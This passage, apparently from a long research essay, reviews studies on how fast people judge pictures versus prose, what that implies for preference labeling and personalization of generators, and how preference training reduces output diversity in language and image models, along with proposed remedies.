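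Studies of web pages had similar results. *The role of visual complexity and prototypicality regarding first impression of websites* (Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2006 study by Lindgaard and colleagues in which ratings after 50 milliseconds correlated at 0.97 with ratings after 500. Ratings after 500 milliseconds correlated at 0.98 with ratings after unlimited viewing. In their own experiments, Tuch and colleagues found that a page's visual complexity affected its ratings after only 17 milliseconds. How typical the page looked had less influence than complexity at first, but as much with longer viewing.

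*The Influence of Viewing Time and Color on Architectural Aesthetic Judgment* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that people who saw photographs of rooms for 200 milliseconds still preferred high ceilings, open spaces and curves. Earlier studies had found the same preferences with three seconds of viewing.

These are all group results, and one person's quick judgments are less reliable. Tractinsky and Klimov describe a study with half-second and ten-second viewings in which each person's judgments were only moderately consistent. A personalized model has to learn from judgments like these.

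*Aesthetic Evaluation of Digitally Reproduced Art Images* (Reymond, Pelowski and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people rated how much they liked paintings after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and again after looking for as long as they wanted. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.83 for laypeople and 0.69 to 0.73 for art and design students. However, the researchers appear to have correlated each participant's average rating over all the paintings. That would show that people who gave higher ratings than others after a brief look also tended to do so after a longer one, but not that they still liked the same paintings.

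### Which reactions take longer?

In *Gist Perception of Image Composition in Abstract Artworks*, Schwabe, Menzel and colleagues (2018) showed abstract drawings to separate groups of about 21 people. Each group had a different viewing time, from 17 milliseconds to as long as they liked. After 50 milliseconds, a group's average ratings of how "ordered" the drawings were already matched those of groups with more time. Ratings of how "pleasing" the drawings were matched less reliably, and Schwabe and colleagues suggest that this judgment depends more on personal taste.

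Lack of time can't be the whole reason. The group with three seconds and the group with unlimited time also failed to match reliably on "pleasing", even though the unlimited group took only 2.8 seconds on average to answer. Different tastes in two small groups could explain the mismatch better.

Other reactions seem to need more than a glance. Verhavert, Wagemans and Augustin (2018), in *Beauty in the blink of an eye*, showed people 54 paintings for between 10 and 500 milliseconds and found that they took longer to judge a painting's impressiveness than its beauty. Nojo (2026), in *Phases of aesthetic judgment in art perception*, tracked the eye movements of 35 people who looked at Japanese woodblock prints until they felt ready to rate them. Eye movements before high and low ratings began to differ clearly only between 6 and 12 seconds into viewing. *Swipes and Saves*, a paper on phone photographs,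 gives a similar time, about six seconds, for first impressions to become more robust.

After the first few seconds, more time with an image may add little to the pleasure or beauty people feel. In *Beauty at a glance* (Brielmann, Vale and Pelli, 2017), 21 people looked at pictures or sucked sweets for 1, 6, 15 or 30 seconds while continuously reporting their pleasure. Pleasure took roughly 2.5 seconds to build up, but neither its strength nor the feeling of beauty depended much on how long the experience lasted (the correlation between beauty and duration was only 0.10). Participants had brought some of the pictures themselves because they found them moving, so they may have needed less time than they would with unfamiliar ones.

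Quick judgments could also favor the wrong pictures. Reymond and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about art liked brightly colored kitsch paintings less after half a second or six seconds than after a tenth of a second. If annotators choose before this appeal wears off, a reward model will learn to reward it. That might contribute to the saturated look of some tuned generators, but nobody in these studies tested this by training a reward model on slow and fast choices.

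### Seconds for pictures, minutes for prose

Annotation times include reading instructions and pressing buttons, so they are longer than a glance. *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024) reports on more than two million votes that the annotation company Rapidata collected on pictures from four generators. A session of up to three choices about preference or plausibility took 12.5 seconds on average, so one choice took between about 4 and 12.5 seconds. Annotators didn't see the prompt for these choices. When they judged which picture matched a caption, a session of two choices took about 15 seconds.

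In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) found that annotators took a median of 18 seconds on a different task, rating one picture for realism and for its match to a caption. Choosing between two pictures may be quicker than rating one. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which comparing paintings took 60% less time than rating them.

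The time a judgment takes also depends on how many images there are to compare. Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024), in *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, asked annotators which of two sets of eight pictures they would rather show to colleagues choosing an image for a presentation. Each comparison took 106 seconds on average, about as long as a choice between two short passages.

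For text, the best figures come from LiteraryTaste. Chung and colleagues report that the survey and 100 pairs of 150-word passages could take two to five hours. That is 1.2 to 3 minutes per pair, or a little less after subtracting the time spent on the survey.

| Task | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two pictures | 4 to 12.5 seconds | not reported |
| Rate one picture on two questions | 14 to 18 seconds | $0.05 |
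| Choose between two sets of eight pictures | 106 seconds | $0.50 |
| Choose between two 150-word passages | up to 1.2 to 3 minutes | about $1 |

Longer texts widen the difference. The English pairs in WritingPreferenceBench average about 2,300 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about nine and a half minutes to read one pair, although an annotator might skim. Comparing two chatbot answers can take longer than reading them if the annotator has to check facts or run code.

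Midjourney originally required 200 ratings for personalization, which take 14 to 42 minutes at the speeds in the table. Making 200 choices between short passages would take 4 to 10 hours, and reading 200 pairs as long as those in WritingPreferenceBench would take about 32 hours. Midjourney later lowered the minimum to 40 ratings, which would take less than ten minutes for pictures and between 48 minutes and two hours for short passages.

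### Can developers afford slow labels?

Because text takes longer to judge than images, developers of text models could get fewer labels for their budget, and users could need more effort to teach a model their taste or to choose among several outputs. The limit on labels is probably the least serious of these problems.

At the LiteraryTaste rates, collecting 100,000 choices between short passages would take 2,000 to 5,000 hours and cost about $100,000, a small sum for a company that trains large language models. That many labels can be enough to be useful. For Ban and colleagues' image generator, 100,000 votes brought most of the improvement that 5 million did. Prose may need more labels than pictures do, but there is no evidence that it needs more than developers could pay for.

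Developers can also get judgments without paying annotators. The people who voted on the Reddit stories in LitBench were reading for pleasure, so developers paid nothing for the time they spent reading. Motwani and colleagues used a language model as the judge and produced stories that people preferred, even though such judges are often wrong about writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on an author's books, which required no ratings.

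In LitBench, careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number for training judges of writing. This suggests that a shortage of labels is not the main problem, because if it were, the largest collections of free votes should produce the best judges.

Slow reading may harm the quality of labels more than their number. An annotator who earns $1 for each pair of passages would make $50 an hour by spending 72 seconds on each pair, and $360 an hour by spending ten. Chung and colleagues removed two of their first 15 participants for taking less than ten seconds a pair and apparently paying no attention. Annotators have less to gain from rushing a choice between two pictures, because it saves only a few seconds.

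Image annotators rush too. Otani and colleagues screened crowdsourcing workers in several ways. The fastest group took a median of 12 seconds per task, and their agreement about realism was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The slowest group took a median of 25 seconds, and their agreement was 0.53. The slowest group also had a record of good work, so their extra time may have been a sign of care rather than the cause of their better agreement. For both images and text, developers can discourage rushing by paying annotators for their time and checking their attention.

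### How many bits does a choice provide?

Speed matters more when a model has to learn one user's taste, because only that user can supply the judgments. Gwern, in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, suggests counting how much information the user puts into a picture. Choosing one of N equally likely options provides log₂ N bits, so picking the best of four pictures provides at most 2 bits, twice the maximum for a choice between two.

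Gwern applied this to a picture of a staring eye in a jar, made with Midjourney for a page on gwern.net. All the figures are upper limits:

| What the user contributed | Bits |
|---|---|
| Prompt of about 40 characters | 20 |
| Five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four | 20 |
| More than 9,000 personalization ratings | 13 |
| Style borrowed from another user | 9 |
| Editing and enlarging | 3 |
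| Total | 65 |

By the same method, a careless blog illustration, made by typing one to three words and taking the first result, contains less than 10 bits. Gwern estimates that a perfect model could reach the picture of the eye in fewer than 30 rounds of choosing the best of four. Real models need more work from the user because many options are malformed or miss the point, and the choices used to reject them don't express the user's taste.

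The figure for personalization is the weakest. Gwern calculated it as log₂ 9,000, which is the information in picking one item out of 9,000. But 9,000 separate choices between two pictures could provide up to 9,000 bits about someone's taste. How much the resulting profile contributes to a single picture depends on how far it narrows the possibilities. If it ruled out all but one in a thousand of the pictures the model might otherwise make, it would contribute about 10 bits to each picture. The estimate of 13 bits may be reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the number of ratings.

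By this count, and at the times in the first table, choices between two pictures provide at most 5 to 14 bits a minute, and choices between two short passages roughly 0.3 to 0.8. A person can therefore give an image model between 6 and 43 times as much information as a language model in the same time. The user makes this effort only once, because a profile can be reused for every later picture or story.

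But PAMELA's user study and Gwern's experience with Midjourney both suggest that more information about a user doesn't always lead to outputs they like much better. Although people can rate pictures quickly, personalizing image generators has not yet brought much measurable benefit, so it is hard to blame slow reading for the lack of similar benefits in prose.

Slow reading would also matter less if a model could learn from a few well-chosen pairs. Fifteen pairs of short passages, the number Chung and colleagues recommend on doubtful evidence, would take 18 to 45 minutes. Users can also skip the comparisons by supplying examples of writing they like.

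### Picking the best of several outputs

Speed has a more direct effect when a user generates several outputs and keeps one. The annotators who compared sets of pictures spent about 6.6 seconds per picture. At that pace, a user could look at about 23 pictures in two and a half minutes. Someone reading 240 words a minute would finish four 150-word drafts in the same time.

If quality follows a bell curve and the user can recognize the best output, the best of 23 will be about 1.9 standard deviations above average and the best of four about 1.0. Nearly six times as many options therefore give slightly less than twice the gain. To match the gain from 23 images, a reader would have to spend more than 14 minutes on 23 short drafts. Few people would read 23 stories of 1,000 words each, which would take more than an hour and a half.

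The calculation assumes that drafts differ from one another as much as pictures do. If a language model writes 23 versions of nearly the same paragraph, the user gains little by choosing the best one, however fast they read.

Readers can save time by abandoning a draft after a clumsy first sentence, much as people in a music study cited by Brielmann and colleagues could tell after 750 milliseconds whether they would like a ten-second excerpt. They can judge style this way, but not whether a story's ending is any good. A language model can also pick out the most promising drafts for the user to read, but this helps only if the model keeps the ones the user would have liked.

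Users can also say what they want instead of choosing. By Gwern's count, a short prompt contributed up to 20 bits, equal to ten rounds of choosing the best of four, and takes a few seconds to type. Prose is also easier to correct, because most people can rewrite a sentence they dislike but few can repaint part of a picture. A user who corrects a draft may therefore lose less time to slow reading than one who keeps asking for new versions.

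### An experiment to isolate speed

Comparing pictures with passages can't show the effect of speed alone, because the two media differ in so many other ways. Researchers would need to change how long judging takes within one medium. They could randomly assign people to three groups that all choose between the same kinds of pictures:

- One group would choose at its own pace for 30 minutes, which allows at least 144 choices.
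- Another would also have 30 minutes but would have to wait two minutes before answering each pair, so it would make only 15 choices.
- The last would have the same two-minute wait but would make 144 choices, spread over several days.

The researchers would then tune a generator to each person's choices and ask everyone to compare the resulting pictures with ones tuned to the average taste, all unlabeled. If the people who made 15 choices gained much less than both other groups, the number of choices that fit into the available time would matter. If the two groups with 144 choices differed, the extra time spent on each pair would matter as well.

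A second test could measure how slow reading affects picking. People would choose from either 4 or 23 pictures, and from either 4 or 23 drafts of a short passage, with enough pay and time to read every draft. They would then say whether they would use the one they picked. If prose disappoints people because it is slow to read, those who read all 23 drafts should be about as satisfied as those who looked at 23 pictures. If they were still much less satisfied, the cause would have to be the drafts themselves or what people expect from prose.

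## Does preference training narrow text more than images?

Choosing the best of several outputs helps only if the outputs differ. Preference training tends to make them more alike in both media, because its objective can make a model almost always produce the kind of output that only a slight majority of people prefer. Some tuned language models and image generators have lost most of their variety, but researchers measured it in different ways, so the figures don't show that text loses more.

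### How a 60% majority becomes 98% of the output

Tuning trades higher scores against drift from the starting model, at a rate set by β. Once the model has found the best balance, making one output slightly more likely at another's expense can't improve it further. That is possible only if this quantity is the same for every output:

r − β × log(new probability / old probability)

Rearranging gives the tuned model's probabilities:

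new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the sum of old probability × e^(r/β) over all possible outputs, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people prefer style A to style B, and the starting model uses each style half the time. The Bradley-Terry scores that fit these choices differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of A by 1.5^(1/0.1), or about 58, so the tuned model uses A about 98% of the time. The chance that two outputs differ in style falls from 50% to about 3%.

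Even if only 55% of people preferred A, it would make up 88% of the output. If people split evenly, the scores would be equal and tuning would not change the starting odds. DPO has the same optimum, so it has the same problem. A β of 0.1 is realistic, since Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) used that value to train story-writing models in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*.

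Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the definition. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every output some probability if the starting model did, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. In the example, style B survives in only one output out of 59. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generators, cites a proof by GX-Chen and colleagues that the same kind of objective causes collapse "by construction" under common settings. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the tendency to collapse to the reward term. A model that only maximized its average reward would always produce A, and the penalty counteracts that tendency.

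The formula doesn't predict which medium narrows more. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* sets β at 0.01 for generating images, a tenth of the value in the story experiment, but the two values aren't comparable because different reward models use different scales. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

### Two other causes of narrowing

The 60/40 example assumes that training reaches the optimum and that the raters' choices reflect what they like. Variety can shrink further if either assumption fails.

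*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a case where training can't reach the optimum. Each output is either valid or invalid, and the ideal model would drop the invalid outputs while keeping the relative probabilities of the valid ones. The network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. When β is small, training then pushes it towards something it can represent, such as producing a handful of outputs that are almost always valid. The model loses variety even among outputs with equal scores, which the formula alone would never cause. A better network or training method might fix this, but the model would still reach 98% in the 60/40 example.

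Raters may also favor familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the starting model)

When α is positive, an ordinary answer scores higher than an unusual one of the same quality. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true quality/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

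Among equally good answers, tuning raises each original probability to the power γ and rescales the results. Even if raters think three metaphors are equally well written, probabilities that start at 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11% with a γ of 2, and 92%, 7% and 1% with a γ of 5.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated assistant answers. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. The answer that a base model (one with pretraining only) gave a higher probability to tended to be rated more helpful. The estimates of α with two base models were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero.

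This is good evidence that raters favor typical answers, but weaker evidence that they do so by mistake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and familiar phrasing may be easier to follow. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the whole answer's total, so they can't be used directly to calculate γ. The size of the effect on stories or poems is therefore uncertain.

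### How much variety do language models lose?

By 2024, several groups, including Kirk and colleagues, had reported that preference-trained language models give less varied answers. Zhang and colleagues have since tracked this loss of variety through the training stages of Tülu 3, an open model family. They had the 70-billion-parameter models continue poems and measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of different continuations.

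Diversity was 45.4% for the base model. It fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and to 10.8% after DPO, a form of preference training. That last step roughly halved the remaining diversity, but supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 70% of the total drop in percentage points. Preference training therefore explains only part of the sameness of a chatbot's prose.

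How much preference training narrows text also depends on the data. Chung and colleagues trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on Reddit stories, with many human-written stories for each prompt. DPO lowered diversity in some cases and left it about the same in others. These models' output was still more varied than that of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers think this may be because the training stories were so varied.

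Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations for *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study of sameness in language models' answers. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, and each model answered each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

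Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the scores of answers to unrelated requests, which are between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above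 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

Schaeffer and colleagues' own data confirms that models concentrate on one idea. Fifteen newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of them included a river, compared with 90.2% of the answers from 43 of the original models. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether the models are narrower than people. The researchers tried to collect some but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

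Neither study compares the same models before and after preference training. Similar pretraining data or training on each other's output could also make models alike.

### How much variety do image generators lose?

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the untuned image generator FLUX.1-dev with versions tuned on HPSv2.1 scores by several methods. Each version received 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, art styles, layouts or tones, such as black and white. The table shows each version's average reward score and three measures of variety. Higher numbers on those three measures mean more variety, but the columns use different scales.

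| Version of FLUX.1-dev | HPSv2.1 score | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align (the paper's own method) | 0.343 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO lost three-quarters of the style coverage and more than half of the tonal variety. Both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO drew nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people. SRPO kept more variety, possibly because it optimized the score less. Its pictures scored lower than the untuned model's, even on the reward model used to tune it.

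*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) measures recall, the share of the untuned model's range of pictures that a tuned version still covers. After reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which discourages drift from the untuned model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a recall of 12% with one reward model and 4% with another. An image generator can evidently lose most of its range even with this penalty.

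Another experiment is often relevant to complaints about generic AI pictures, though it provides little evidence about preference training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had an image generator draw a picture from a prompt and a second model describe it, then used the description as the next prompt. They ran 700 of these loops for 100 rounds each. In one loop, a politician studying documents turned into people reading in a library, and then into a luxurious red room.

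The final pictures fell into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors. The clustering method that produced these groups would find groups in almost any collection, so the stronger result is that very different prompts drifted to the same few scenes. When Hintze and colleagues tried four generators with four describers, the choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%.

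The sameness may therefore come more from what a description leaves out than from how the generator draws. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the motifs largely to the training images, because people photograph some things far more than others. The experiment didn't compare models with and without preference training, so it can't separate these causes from the effects of that training.

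### Does random noise keep images varied?

A diffusion model starts every picture from fresh noise, so two pictures for the same prompt almost always differ visibly. A language model also uses chance, but one token at a time. If it gives one opening idea a 95% probability, the later draws mostly change the details. Zhang and colleagues show three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

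However, noise doesn't guarantee variety. Tuning can make a generator turn different noise into the same face or glossy style, as the recall figures suggest. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes this to scoring each picture alone. If four pictures of the same woman from the same angle all score well, the reward model can't lower their scores for being alike.

A language model can imitate the random noise that an image generator starts from. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* prompts the model to write a random string and then derive its answer from that string. This made the answers more varied, and it did better than the other methods tried on NoveltyBench, a diversity test. Text may therefore be narrow partly because models lack a good source of randomness when they choose the main idea.

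Varied prompts can make narrowing harder to notice. A dragon and a teapot in the same glossy style are still obviously different pictures, while two stories about different subjects can be recognizably similar because they share a heroine's name or a final twist. People may overlook sameness more easily in images, but this is a guess, and users did notice the shared style of "the Midjourney look".

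These measurements can't show whether preference training narrows text more than images either. The poem figures compare several answers to one prompt, while the FLUX figures test whether a generator produces the different things described in different prompts. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) uses a measure closer to the one for poems, the average distance between pairs of pictures. But a distance of 0.2 between two pictures may not seem as large as the same distance between two poems.

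Human ratings could put text and images on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues asked raters how different two outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). With ordinary prompts, poems averaged 1.90, jokes 1.83 and stories 2.74. Researchers could ask the same question about pictures generated before and after tuning, and collect human-made poems and pictures for the same prompts as a baseline.

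### Does one score fit nobody?

Gwern argues that training on a single quality score is wrong in principle, however good the raters are. People like different things, so the score describes an average taste. Hiring editors or artists only changes whose taste goes into the average. The harm grows as selection gets stronger, because the highest-scoring outputs are rarely any particular person's favorites.

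The reply is that tuning on an average score still helps people on average. In the 60/40 example, one output from the starting model matches a person's preferred style half the time. After tuning, that chance rises to 98% for people who prefer A and falls to 2% for people who prefer B, so the average rises from 50% to about 60%.

The earlier estimates from repeated ratings show how both sides can be right. For abstract images, stable preferences accounted for 67% of the variation in ratings, and shared taste made up 20 of those 67 percentage points. If tastes follow bell curves, a one-in-10,000 picture by a perfect measure of shared taste would, on average, be about as good as a one-in-50 picture by an individual's own taste. That is far better than a random picture, but far worse than what a perfect measure of that person's taste could find. For real-world scenes, where people agree more,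 the equivalent figure would be about one in 700.

Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for abstract art and other areas where tastes diverge, and for users who want something exceptional. It doesn't show that a shared score leaves most people worse off. Real reward models also measure shared preferences imperfectly, and over-optimization can make the results worse for nearly everyone. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings of each answer and found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers of similar overall quality that divided the raters.

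### What do the remedies cost?

The simplest remedies change only the prompt. Verbalized sampling asks a language model for several responses, such as five stories, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most typical answer to a request for one story is a stereotypical story, while the most typical answer to a request for several with probabilities is a varied set. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. After DPO, the diversity of Tülu 3's poems stayed at about 30% with verbalized sampling, compared with 10.8% with ordinary prompting. Human raters' average diversity scores also rose, from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories.

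The basic version lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models, and quality fell further when the model wrote too many answers at once. The probabilities may not be essential. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking GPT-4o for all the answers to simple questions produced 93% of those answers within 100 attempts, compared with 78% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. But Zhang and colleagues' raters saw almost no more variety in stories written as a plain list than in stories written separately.

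Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and more answers were hard to classify. The researchers didn't measure how good the metaphors were.

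Chung and colleagues, from Midjourney and New York University, changed the training instead. Their diversity-weighted DPO multiplies the penalty for each pair by the winning story's deviation, which is its average distance from the other stories for the same prompt:

penalty = deviation of the winner × ordinary DPO penalty

The method rescales the deviations so that the smallest is 0 and the average is 1. Suppose four stories have average distances of 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45. Their weights are then 0, 0, 1 and 3. Pairs won by the most unusual story count three times as much as usual, and pairs won by either of the two most typical stories don't count at all. The model still learns only from stories that readers preferred, but it learns most from the unusual ones.

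The method needs many stories per prompt. With at most four, the quality score dropped, probably because too many winning stories had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced diversity somewhat. Some of the variety may also come from stories that stray from the request. For example, one prompt was a line of dialogue telling a frightened new king that he now rules. GPT-4o wrote four stories about people daunted by a new position, while the diversity-weighted model's four included one about a child who meets spirits while diving.

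Other methods reward variety directly. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) reward a model for the quality of its answers and for how much they differ in meaning. But answers that vary by one measure can still be repetitive by another. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that stories still converged on similar emotional arcs and types of opening after training meant to preserve diversity. More varied training data also has limits. *PRISM* (2026) cites work on reasoning and code in which extra solutions didn't help when training reduced them to one dominant approach.

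For images, Chen, Hu and colleagues correct the reward model. They noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. Their method, D²-Align, learns a similar adjustment by changing the prompt's embedding so that the untuned generator's pictures score well. It then tunes the generator on the adjusted score. The method kept or increased variety on every measure in the table. The tuned model's score on GenEval, which tests whether pictures have the right objects, colors and positions, fell slightly, from 66.3% to 63.6%.

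The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes a method that varies pictures in directions that shouldn't affect their quality. The method increased diversity by 9% to 43% without reducing how well the pictures matched human preferences. Compared with other tuning methods, the remedy in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* kept Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures closer to the untuned model's, but moved Stable Diffusion 1.5's further away.

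### Does more variety give one person a better fit?

Variety helps users who can choose among several outputs. Suppose a user sees four outputs in the 60/40 example. With the starting model, there is a 94% chance that at least one is in the style they prefer. With the tuned model, the chance is nearly 100% for people who prefer A but only 7% for people who prefer B, or 63% on average. The tuning therefore improves a single output for the average user but makes a set of four worse.

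Chung and colleagues' human evaluation comes close to testing this. Evaluators saw summaries of two sets of four stories and chose the set with the best story. They chose the diversity-weighted model's set over GPT-4o's 68% of the time and GPT-4o's 24% of the time, and were undecided about the rest. The comparison with ordinary DPO is fairer because the training data was the same. Evaluators chose the diversity-weighted model's set 50% of the time and the DPO model's 34% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

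The evaluators were five of the paper's authors, although they didn't know which model had written which set. They judged summaries, which didn't show the prose style, and the result pools three votes per comparison. It is weak evidence that the best story in a varied set is better than the best in a less varied one, but it doesn't show that each reader found a story closer to their own taste.

More variety can be worse for someone who takes the first output. In the 60/40 example, returning to an even mix of styles would lower the average chance of getting the preferred style from 60% to 50%.
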